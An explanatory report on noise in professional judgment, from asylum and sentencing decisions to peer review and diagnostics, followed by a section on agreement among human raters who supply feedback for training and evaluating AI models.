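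If every case before the bench of seven has one right answer, the minimum error rate is lowest when the law requires a grant in 30% of cases, the median judge's rate. The judges' rates differ from 30% by 12.9 points on average, so even then at least 12.9% of decisions are wrong. If a fifth of the cases are indeterminate, the minimum falls to 5.7%. It reaches zero only if at least half are indeterminate, because the judges who grant 10% and 60% of cases would decide at least half of them differently, and both would have to be right.

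If each Chinese claim in New York had one right answer, judges decided at least 20% of them wrongly. This minimum is higher than the 13% from halving the lowest possible disagreement rate because it uses the whole spread of the judges' grant rates. If 20% of the claims were indeterminate, at least 10% of the decisions were wrong. For every judge to have been free of error, at least 84% of the claims must have been indeterminate, which would be an odd thing to believe about a legal standard. Otherwise, some judges rejected people whom the law protected or admitted people whom it did not. Errors here include errors of fact, such as disbelieving an honest applicant.

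These are only minimums, and error can fall while disagreement rises. Fischman imagines two judges who decide every case wrongly in the same way, then adds a third who decides every case correctly. Disagreement rises from zero to 67%, while the error rate falls from 100% to 67%.

Which reforms make sense also depends on how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes and how much from law that allows either result. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training for immigration judges and closer review on appeal, which should reduce mistakes. But where the law allows either result, an appeals court might only be replacing one official's discretion with another's.

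### Whether judges rank cases alike

The lower limit on disagreement equals the true figure only if judges are monotonic, meaning that a stricter judge is stricter in every case. Economists have long made the same assumption when they use random assignment of judges to estimate, for example, how prison affects people's later lives. Sigstad tested this assumption in *Monotonicity among Judges*, using courts where several judges vote on the same case.

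The assumption failed in up to 50% of the cases on which judges disagree, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026), a summary of the research. It suggests that a judge who is tough on drug offences may be lenient towards white-collar crime. In the detailed results, at least one pair of judges reversed their usual order in 35% of cases in the São Paulo Appeal Court, 42% in the US Supreme Court and 49% in Brazil's Superior Court, though the last figure is based on only 76 cases.

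These percentages overstate how erratic judges are, because a case counts if even one pair of judges is reversed. Nine justices form 36 pairs, and in the Supreme Court cases that counted, an average of 3.3 pairs were reversed. The strictest and most lenient members of a court changed places in only 4.3% of the São Paulo cases and 1.1% of the Supreme Court cases. The gap in grant rates is therefore a fairly good guide to disagreement between judges at opposite extremes, but a poor one for judges whose rates are close.

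Two São Paulo judges, Castro and Coelho, were typical of judges with neighbouring grant rates. Coelho was stricter in 14% of the 59 cases they decided together, and Castro in 3%. Their grant rates in these cases were about 11 points apart, but they disagreed in 17% of them. If we compared only grant rates, two judges with identical rates would appear to agree perfectly, however often they disagreed.

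Statistical tests on single-judge records are unlikely to detect such reversals. Sigstad deleted the labels that linked votes on the same case, so the data looked as if each judge had sat alone, and ran the standard tests for monotonicity. None gave sound evidence of a violation, although the original votes plainly showed that monotonicity had failed. A court that passes these tests may still have judges who rank applicants quite differently.

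Panels also have a drawback, because their members influence one another. In São Paulo, one judge writes a preliminary opinion and votes first, and two colleagues then vote. Fischman's lower limit, applied to the first votes alone, implies that two judges should disagree in at least 7% of cases. When they sat together, they disagreed in 0.6%. Many evidently preferred not to dissent, so panel votes are no guide to how often the same judges would disagree if each decided alone. The votes can still show how often judges reverse their usual order, provided that the reluctance to dissent suppresses reversals and ordinary disagreements equally.

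### Canadian appeals with two stages

Canada's Federal Court avoids much of this difficulty. It hears appeals in two stages from people the refugee board has turned down. One judge decides whether the applicant has an arguable case, and if so, a second judge holds a full hearing. The court assigns judges more or less at random at both stages. *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) used the second judge's decisions to check the first judge's.

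A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose that first-stage judges A and B each send 14 of every 100 appeals to a hearing. Their equal rates are consistent with their never disagreeing. But suppose that seven of A's fourteen appeals succeed at the hearing and only four of B's do. Chance decides who conducts the hearings, so, luck aside, the difference must come from which appeals A and B let through. At least three in every 100 appeals would succeed at a hearing and get one from A but not from B. B also let through ten appeals that would fail, against A's seven, so A would have stopped at least three of those. The two judges therefore disagree on at least six appeals in 100. The reasoning is the same as for claims sorted by country, except that here the appeals are sorted by hearing outcome, which is much closer to the merits.

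A later version of the study used successive stages to calculate that judges across the whole court disagree on at least 17% of all appeals. They approved only 14% on average, so the formula for a large bench puts the maximum possible disagreement at about 24%. The judges' decisions were therefore closer to a lottery than to perfect agreement. Existing methods would have put the lower limit at about 7%. They miss the other ten points or more, which come largely from judges who approve similar numbers of people but choose different ones. This pattern noise was evidently greater in Canada than the level noise that shows up in grant rates.

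The 2017 draft separately estimates pattern noise alone by comparing judges who approve the same share of appeals. This estimate depends on a statistical model of how judges misjudge the strength of a case. Under that model, equally strict judges disagree on 13% of appeals, and a judge would reject 58% of those that an equally strict colleague approves. *Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics* (Norris, 2018) describes the 13% as roughly halfway between perfect consistency and flipping coins. The 13% doesn't conflict with the 17%, which covers judges of differing strictness and doesn't require such a model.

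Several other findings make the model more credible. Norris surveyed refugee lawyers about individual judges, and their opinions matched the estimates of how consistent those judges were. Judges became more consistent with experience, especially in their first year. Heavy workloads made judges less consistent during their first five years but had no effect on experienced ones. Judges appointed after a 1988 reform, which gave a committee of legal experts a veto over candidates, were more consistent than those appointed before it.

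Norris also found some evidence that the judges were misreading the strength of individual cases rather than following different views of the law. If that is right, part of the pattern noise may be occasion noise. Either way, the effect on applicants was large. On the model's estimates, 19.4% of the board's refusals would have been overturned if everyone had received a full hearing, instead of the 6% that were, a difference of about 7,700 families between 1995 and 2012.

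### Giving every evaluator the same items

People who evaluate AI systems can avoid most of this inference, because they can give the same answers to every human rater and every AI judge and count how often they disagree. In New York, the grant rates from 2,593 decisions placed the disagreement rate only within a 25-point range. If the court had instead sent each of 400 claims to two randomly chosen judges, it would have known the disagreement rate to within about five points either way.

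Developers lose this advantage if they compare only overall rates. Two AI judges that each mark 30% of answers as unsafe may be marking the same answers, or they may disagree on 60% of all answers. Sending each answer to only one human rater recreates the courts' problem, which developers can solve by giving even a modest sample to two raters. But the raters must work separately, and an AI judge must not see another evaluator's verdict before giving its own. Otherwise their agreement may be as uninformative as the 0.6% disagreement rate in São Paulo.

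## Noise in other professional judgment

Researchers have given identical cases to sentencing judges, insurers, scientists and doctors, and measured how far they disagreed.

### Sentencing judges

*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes how fifty federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced the same offenders in the spring of 1974. The judges worked from presentence reports, in which a probation officer sets out the crime and the offender's background. Twenty of the reports came from real files, with names and dates changed, and were typical of these courts' cases.

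The sentences for one extortionist ranged from three years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. In both that case and a bank robbery, at least six judges imposed 15 years or more and at least six others imposed five years or less, so a few eccentric judges can't account for the spread. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison.

The last figure is the best known, but it exaggerates the problem, because one dissenter among fifty is enough to break unanimity. The rate at which two judges disagree does not depend on how many judges took part. Partridge and Eldridge did not calculate it, but for each case they list the sentences at several points between the harshest and the most lenient, which shows roughly how many judges chose prison. Those counts imply that two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed about prison in 22% to 32% of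 the twenty cases. Disagreement was much higher in some cases. Ten judges from the smaller districts split five to five over a post office embezzler, so a random pair of them would have disagreed 56% of the time.

Only two of these judges were consistently harsh, and only one was consistently lenient. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the fifty sentences in each of thirteen cases and averaged each judge's ranks. For 29 judges, the average fell within three places of the middle, but 26 of them were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. Differences between the judges' average ranks account for only about a fifth of the variance in ranks. The rest is pattern noise mixed with some occasion noise. Judges with more than five years on the bench disagreed about as much as newer ones.

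A judge may take less care when nobody will go to prison, which would exaggerate the disagreement. But all the judges read the same report, whereas in real cases probation officers differ too. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the experiment reasonably approximated what happened in court. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein go further, saying that such studies almost certainly understate the noise because real judges see much more information, some of it irrelevant. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it by having several judges independently sentence the same live defendant. Parole reduced the differences in time served. The extortionist would have become eligible for release after one year under the lightest sentence and after six years and eight months under the heaviest.

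In a later national survey, reported in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) interviewed 264 federal judges and asked them to sentence sixteen invented offenders, half bank robbers and half fraudsters. Each case consisted of seven facts, such as the offender's age, role and criminal record. Most took one of two extreme values. For instance, the offender had either no record or a dozen arrests and four convictions.

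The main analysis covers 208 of the judges, whose prison sentences averaged seven years. Differences between the cases explained 45% of the variance in prison time, and differences between the judges' average severity explained 21%. The degrees of freedom in the paper's table imply that the 45% already includes every combination of case facts, so the remaining 34% must come entirely from judges responding differently to particular cases. The paper instead attributes the 34% partly to interactions between judges and facts and partly to interactions between the facts themselves.

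In the worked grid's terms, level noise was about 2.7 years, pattern noise 3.4 years and total noise 4.3 years. Pattern noise made up about 60% of the noise variance, a smaller share than in the 1974 experiment.

The disparity in the decision to imprison was larger than "modest", the word Clancy and colleagues use for it. They call it modest because the judges' general severity explained only 10% of the variance in that decision. But another 53% came from interactions, and they report that most interactions in the survey were between judges and cases.

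Much of this pattern noise could be explained. The largest part reflected disagreement about how much worse bank robbery is than fraud. Judges also had different aims, and a majority named the same main goal for the sentence in only three of the sixteen cases. Those who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to impose the longest terms, and those who hoped for rehabilitation the shortest. However, the judges named their aims after choosing the sentence, so some may have been justifying a number they had already picked.

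Findings of this kind helped persuade Congress to create sentencing guidelines in 1984.

### Insurers and financial firms

Kahneman became interested in noise while advising an insurance company. Its executives wrote five realistic cases for the underwriters, who set premiums, and five for the claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. Each employee assessed two or three cases alone, without knowing that the exercise was about consistency. Noise was the difference between two employees' figures for the same case, as a percentage of the average of those figures.

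According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of *Noise*, the median difference between two professionals judging the same case at an insurance company was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. Most executives expected 10% or less. At 55%, two premiums that average $10,000 would be $7,250 and $12,750. The company usually gave a customer's request to whichever underwriter was free, so it never saw the quote another underwriter would have given.

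Kahneman and colleagues reported similar results in the Harvard Business Review in 2016, from two audits of about 70 and about 50 professionals. Managers expected the professionals' judgments to differ by 5% to 10%, but the average difference was 48% in the first audit and 60% in the second. People with at least five years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else, at 46% and 62%. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm whose analysts valued the same company from the same accounts and differed by 44% on average.

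These audits are weaker evidence than the sentencing studies. The firms are anonymous, so some of the results may come from the same company, and outsiders cannot inspect the cases or the answers. The people who reported the audits also advised firms on how to reduce noise, so they had a financial reason to find a lot of it. The estimates of what noise costs are even less reliable. One executive put the annual cost in underwriting in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while Kahneman, on the podcast People I (Mostly) Admire, said that noise probably cost the company more than a billion a year. Still, the executives' guesses about the amount of noise were wrong by a factor of about five, and only a very unrepresentative set of cases could explain an error that large.

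### Conference reviewers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested its selection process in 2014. Several reviewers score each submitted paper, and a more senior researcher recommends whether to accept it. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the process that year, split the reviewers into two committees and sent about a tenth of the papers to both. They revisit the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

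| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%, and most of their agreement was on papers to reject. The second committee rejected half of the 44 papers that the first accepted. Two committees that accepted papers at random at the same rates would have disagreed on 39%, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.33.

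The conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, when it was several times larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. About half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the conference had rerun the review. The decisions were already arbitrary in the first experiment, and growth had evidently not made them more so.

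These were real decisions about real papers, so the main doubt about the sentencing experiments does not apply here. Each committee had also combined several opinions on every paper, and single reviewers would presumably have disagreed more often.

Cortes and Lawrence later counted the papers' citations. The reviewers' scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers, but some correlation among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the result is consistent with the committees having agreed mostly on which papers to reject.

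### The same person twice

None of these studies can separate occasion noise from pattern noise, because nobody judged the same case twice. Doctors and forensic examiners are easier to retest. They are unlikely to remember their first answer after several months, because one slide or fingerprint looks much like another.

In *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, Jackson and colleagues (2017) had 49 American pathologists examine 60 breast biopsies, then re-examine the same slides at least nine months later. They also reported how often different pathologists agreed in the first round.

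| Diagnosis | Same pathologist agreed | Different pathologists agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

Atypia means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. Pathologists disagreed with their own earlier readings of atypia 47% of the time, compared with 57% for two different pathologists. The gap was also small for the other diagnoses. Most of the apparent difference of opinion between pathologists would therefore remain if a single pathologist read every slide.

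Fingerprint examiners are more consistent. They compare a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person and judge the pair a match, a non-match or inconclusive. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners, each on 25 pairs of prints they had seen about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated their decision on 90.0% of pairs from the same finger and 85.9% of pairs from different fingers.

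Most of the changes were to or from "inconclusive", and they were concentrated on difficult pairs. An examiner who is close to the line between two categories may see almost the same thing both times and still change the verdict. The retest also included four false matches, and none of the examiners repeated theirs. False matches are the most dangerous kind of error because they can incriminate an innocent person. Examiners did repeat 30% of the errors in which they had wrongly ruled out a match. Some of these errors were therefore occasion noise, which a second look can catch, but a second look would miss others.

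Numerical estimates can vary even more. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study in which software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, and their two answers differed by 71% on average. That is more than the gap between different professionals in either of the 2016 audits, though forecasting programming time may be harder than the work in those firms.

### Irrelevant influences

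Some occasion noise may have identifiable causes. For asylum, the best evidence concerns the order of cases. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) analysed about 150,000 decisions by American immigration judges and found that judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. The effect was strongest among judges with moderate grant rates who decided both cases on the same day.

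The proposed explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical results is due to end. A judge who has just seen a strong claim may expect the next one to be weak, although the two are unrelated. The effect was larger after two grants in a row, as this explanation predicts. But the study could not rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary claim looks worse after an excellent one. Non-random ordering is a less likely explanation. If courts tended to schedule similar cases together, grants would follow grants more often than expected by chance, and the study found the opposite.

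By one estimate, about 2% of asylum decisions would have gone the other way if the previous case had ended differently. That is serious for the applicants affected, but it is a small part of the noise in asylum decisions, because the choice of judge could change a typical applicant's chances by more than 50 percentage points.

There is no good reason to believe that hot weather makes judges less likely to grant asylum. Heyes and Saberian (2019) reported this effect in *Temperature and Decisions*, a study of 207,000 immigration cases. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein repeat the finding and advise asylum seekers to hope for a cool day. In *No, Judges Are Not Influenced by Outdoor Temperature*, Spamann (2022) corrected errors in the data and code, which reduced the estimate by two-thirds and left it indistinguishable from zero. When Spamann included decisions from 1990 to 2019, the estimate's sign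 reversed.

The most famous claim of this kind comes from *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges ruled for about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The share returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down, so that they fall back on the easy answer of leaving a prisoner where he is.

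This requires strong and weak cases to be spread evenly through each session. For *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) asked the people involved and learned that the cases were not spread evenly. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. This weakens the objection but does not eliminate it, because the order may have depended on other factors missing from the data.

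Timing may explain some of the rest. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took about seven minutes on average, and refusals about five. If a judge avoids starting a case that looks long just before a break, the last cases heard will be short, and short cases are mostly refusals. Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, simulated judges who planned their time this way and were never tired or hungry. Their favourable rulings also declined over a session, so at least part of the reported effect could be an artefact.

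The size of the effect is also a reason for suspicion. In *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (2017), the psychologist Daniël Lakens points out that psychological effects are hardly ever this large. If hunger could reduce the share of favourable decisions from 65% to almost nothing, people would have noticed long ago that doctors, teachers and drivers performed far worse before lunch. Meals may still have a small effect, but the study gives no usable estimate of it. *Noise* nevertheless presents the finding as established, without mentioning the critics.

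### Comparing the results

| Field and task | Who judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing: prison or not (Partridge and Eldridge) | 50 judges, 20 cases | Pairwise disagreement | 22–32% |
| Peer review: accept or reject (NeurIPS 2014) | Two committees, 166 papers | Pairwise disagreement | 26% |
| Peer review: accept or reject (NeurIPS 2021) | Two committees per paper, 882 papers | Pairwise disagreement | 23% |
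| Breast biopsies: atypia (Jackson and colleagues) | Different pathologists | Pairwise disagreement | 57% |
| Breast biopsies: atypia (Jackson and colleagues) | Same pathologist, 9+ months apart | Changed diagnosis | 47% |
| Fingerprints: same finger (Ulery and colleagues) | Same examiner, 7 months apart | Changed decision | 10% |
| Fingerprints: different fingers (Ulery and colleagues) | Same examiner, 7 months apart | Changed decision | 14% |
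| Sentencing: length of prison term (Clancy and colleagues) | 208 judges, 16 cases | Standard deviation on the same case | 4.3 years (average sentence 7 years) |
| Insurance: premiums (strategy+business) | Underwriters | Median relative difference | 55% |
| Insurance: cost of claims (strategy+business) | Claims adjusters | Median relative difference | 43% |
| Asylum: effect of the previous case (Chen and colleagues) | Immigration judges | Fall in chance of a grant | Up to 3.3 points |

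The first three rows are the easiest to compare, because each gives the chance that two independent decisions on the same yes-or-no question will differ. Fischman's estimate for Chinese asylum claims in New York, 27% to 52%, is the same kind of figure. Base rates still affect the comparison. The sentencing judges chose prison somewhat more than half the time, and guessing at that rate would have produced disagreement in nearly half of cases. Guessing at the 2014 reviewers' rate would have produced disagreement in 39%. The two groups' raw disagreement was about the same, so the judges probably did a little better relative to chance.

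The two atypia rows can be compared with each other but not directly with the first three rows, because they cover only the hardest category and pathologists chose among four diagnoses. Including the easy slides would lower both figures. The fingerprint rows also count changes among more than two answers, and a change from "match" to "inconclusive" is less serious than a reversal. Even so, the atypia and fingerprint retests are the closest human equivalent to running an AI judge twice on the same input.

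The two insurance rows use the same measure and come from the same company, so they can be compared, and the underwriters were noisier than the adjusters. The 55% is a relative difference between premiums, not the share of premiums that were wrong, so it cannot be compared with a 26% disagreement rate. A firm could calculate a disagreement rate from the premiums by choosing a threshold, such as the highest premium a customer would accept, and counting how often two underwriters fell on opposite sides of it.

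The asylum row measures only the influence of the previous case, while the other rows measure all the noise in a set of judgments. A judge unaffected by the previous case could still be inconsistent for many other reasons.

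## Agreement among human feedback raters

When human raters choose between two answers, most published agreement rates are between 63% and 81%. The rate depends on who the raters are, which guidelines they follow and how much the answers differ.

### From a choice to a reward

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), language models at OpenAI wrote short summaries of Reddit posts. A rater read each post with two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The written guidelines ranked capturing the essence of the post first, then clarity and accuracy, and style last, but gave no firm rule for trading one quality against another. The project collected 64,832 of these comparisons.

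A reward model gives each summary a score r, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater will prefer summary A to summary B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Under the reward model, the chance that a rater prefers one output to another is 50% when their scores are equal, 73% when the first leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. A test score can be calculated without a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues counted how often raters preferred a model's summary to one written by a person, which was 61% of the time for the smaller of their two models.

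Suppose that 72 of 100 raters prefer summary A to summary B. The best-fitting score for A is then about 0.94 higher than the score for B. This gap would be the same whether all 100 raters leaned slightly towards A and wavered, or 72 were sure of A and 28 were equally sure of B, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the raters had a weak preference or were divided.

OpenAI later had raters rank four to nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and a rater who misjudges one answer can get eight of those pairs wrong. The number of pairs therefore overstates the number of independent judgments.

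### Early agreement figures

Hired raters and researchers had different ideas of a good summary in the project behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). When both groups chose the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the raters only 38% to 44% of the time. Guessing would have produced 25% agreement. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the models from this project wrote summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought were fairly poor.

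Stiennon's team therefore trained its raters closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. Raters then agreed with each other on 72% of pairs, which made them about as consistent as the researchers who wrote their guidelines, who agreed on 73% of a subset. InstructGPT's screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

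Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers mostly used their own judgment of what was helpful or harmful, and the researchers hoped the variety of judgments would make up for lighter checking. The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time.

The best-known figure for agreement among human raters is 81%, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Its 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared answers by six models to 80 questions. The 81% excludes ties, and agreement fell to 63% when ties counted as a third possible verdict. Many of the choices behind the 81% were easy, because excluding ties removes many of the pairs on which people see little difference, and the six models ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker systems. In *Rating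 Roulette* (2025), raw agreement for the same benchmark was 82.7%, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.478.

### Expert raters in 2025 and 2026

Specialists don't clearly agree more often than general raters. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experienced professionals compared an AI system's work with a human professional's on tasks from their own occupations, spending an average of 109 minutes on a first assessment. They agreed 70.8% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other doesn't. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a person's, they rated GPT-5's version better 23% of the time.

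HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, has physicians judge whether an answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Nearly all cases had exactly two raters, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and guessing at that rate would have produced disagreement on 35% of cases. Kappa is therefore just under 0.4, close to the 0.33 for the NeurIPS committees of 2014.

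Experts in *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, agreed more closely on a similar task, with a kappa of 0.589. Macro F1 is another measure of agreement, which takes one rater's verdicts as correct and weights "met" and "not met" equally. The PRBench experts scored 0.813 on it, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.681 for physicians in a sample of HealthBench judgments. PRBench's criteria may have been clearer, or its answers easier to tell apart.

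In Anthropic's test of research judgment, the task is to pick which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) estimates that such researchers match the answer key on 77% of the test's 92 pairs. This figure probably overstates how often they would agree on proposals in general, because Anthropic deliberately looked for cases on which people agree.

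Agreement on finer scales can be much lower. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed ratings of 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Six volunteers scored each message from 0 to 4 for how well it described the change, and all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages.

| Data | Raters and task | Measure | Result |
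|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Contractors choosing between two summaries | Raw agreement | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Two groups of contractors comparing answers | Raw agreement | 73% and 77% |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | Crowdworkers compared with researchers | Raw agreement | 63% |
| MT-Bench | Mostly graduate students, ties left out | Raw agreement | 81% |
| *GDPval* | Occupational experts, AI against human work | Agreement with half credit | 71% |
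| HealthBench | Physicians, criterion met or not | Cases without a split | 77.5% |
| *PRBench* | Experts, criterion met or not | Cohen's kappa | 0.59 |
| Commit messages | Six volunteers scoring from 0 to 4 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.57 |

The first four rows correspond to disagreement on 19% to 37% of pairs, compared with 22% to 32% across the NeurIPS and sentencing studies. Human raters are therefore about as inconsistent as these professionals when measured by raw disagreement rates.

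### Why raters disagree

Raters may disagree because they make careless errors, read vague guidelines differently, face two answers of nearly equal quality, or want different things. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats inattention and unclear guidelines as sources of noise, and disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to sort disagreements by cause. They used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, and selected the pairs on which raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was strong. These made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The most frequent were:

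| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| An error in one of the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not mistakes by raters. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the raters. A careless click on the shorter of two answers would look like a preference for brevity. The last row doesn't measure carelessness either, because it concerns errors in the answers, which a rater may have missed or may have noticed and thought unimportant. The study also left out pairs with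 only slight preferences, so it provides little evidence about near-equal answers.

The share of careless errors remains unknown and cannot be estimated from the HealthBench data, because no physician judged a case twice. When MT-Bench raters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment, and the raters were willing to change 34% of those choices. Some had presumably overlooked something, but others may have deferred to a fluent explanation.

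The evidence about vague guidelines is better. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), people sorted responses from Llama 2, a Meta model, into categories such as refusals and partial answers. They disagreed on about 8% of responses before there were written guidelines and about 3% afterwards, though practice may also have helped. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts using different scoring rubrics gave scores ranging from 0% to 100% on one case.

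Missing information also increases disagreement. HealthBench physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Doctors can evidently agree that an answer handles an unsettled medical question well. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

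Raters also disagree more when the answers are close in quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons but only about 65% of the hardest, which were between two summaries by the same model. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored answers by a tiny GPT-2 model, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. In *GDPval*, experts agreed most about the weakest models. Agreement may therefore fall as models improve, even if the raters are just as careful.

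Differences in physicians' leniency, or level noise, seem to matter little. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in physicians' verdicts to them. They classify the 81.8% left after accounting for physicians and criteria as pattern and occasion noise, but this overstates the noise because it includes real differences between good and bad answers. The rate at which two physicians disagree implies that noise makes up about 61% of the variance. Level noise is then about 4% of the noise, compared with about 40% in the national survey of sentencing judges.

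Careless errors are always noise. Disagreement caused by vague guidelines is also noise, even though each rater may be consistently following a sensible reading of them. The developer should fix it. Disagreement over nearly equal answers is usually noise that does little harm, because choosing either answer loses little quality. Differences in taste and values are noise only where the developer wants a single standard, such as for refusals.

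### Whether to keep the disagreement

Developers often reduce several raters' choices to a majority verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way favoured one answer about as decisively when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. Training on each rater's choice separately did not solve the problem. A language model trained on these rewards learns to satisfy one group of users as if everyone agreed with them.

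Their alternative predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. It was better at distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1). Borgohain and Mariathas point out that keeping the distribution also helps with testing, because it would let testers distinguish a model that was wrong from one whose answer matched the view of a minority of physicians.

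Developers could also model raters as individuals or as members of groups. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. If older people consistently wanted shorter answers, for instance, a model could learn that preference, but it could not predict who would click the wrong button. It can learn a group's preferences only if the raters include members of that group. None of the 21 raters who answered a survey by Stiennon and colleagues was over 60.

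The main objection is that training still needs a single target. A model gives one answer at a time, and the usual training method maximises one number, so the developer must reduce any distribution of scores to a number. Averaging lets the majority outvote everyone else. Using the lowest plausible score gives a minority something like a veto, which may make sense for dangerous requests but not for poems. Asking the user to clarify avoids the choice in some cases, but a reward model or AI judge that must pick a winner may penalise a model for asking. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or signal among the field's open questions.

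The objection is convincing about training but gives no reason to discard the individual choices, since a developer who keeps them can still calculate a majority at any time. They can't be recovered from the majority alone. Often only one person judged the pair, so there are no separate choices to keep. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single choice per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

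### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that each choice has a right answer and that two raters are each right with probability a, independently of one another. They agree if both are right, with probability a², or if both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)², since there is only one wrong answer to choose. So

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a, and assuming that raters do better than chance, gives

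a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 81% therefore implies that each rater is right about 89% of the time. Agreement of 72% implies 83%, and agreement of 63% implies 75%.

These are close to the most favorable estimates the data allow. The lowest average error rate possible with 19% disagreement is 9.5%, and the formula gives 10.6%. The true rate may be much higher, because some pairs are harder than others. If 62% of pairs were obvious and the raters guessed at random on the other 38%, they would still agree on 81% of pairs, but each would have an error rate of 19%.

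Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to check facts, and they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Two raters who are both impressed by a fake link will agree on the wrong answer. If all raters chose the wrong answer on 10% of pairs and erred independently on the rest, 81% agreement would imply 79% accuracy, rather than the 89% implied if all errors were independent.

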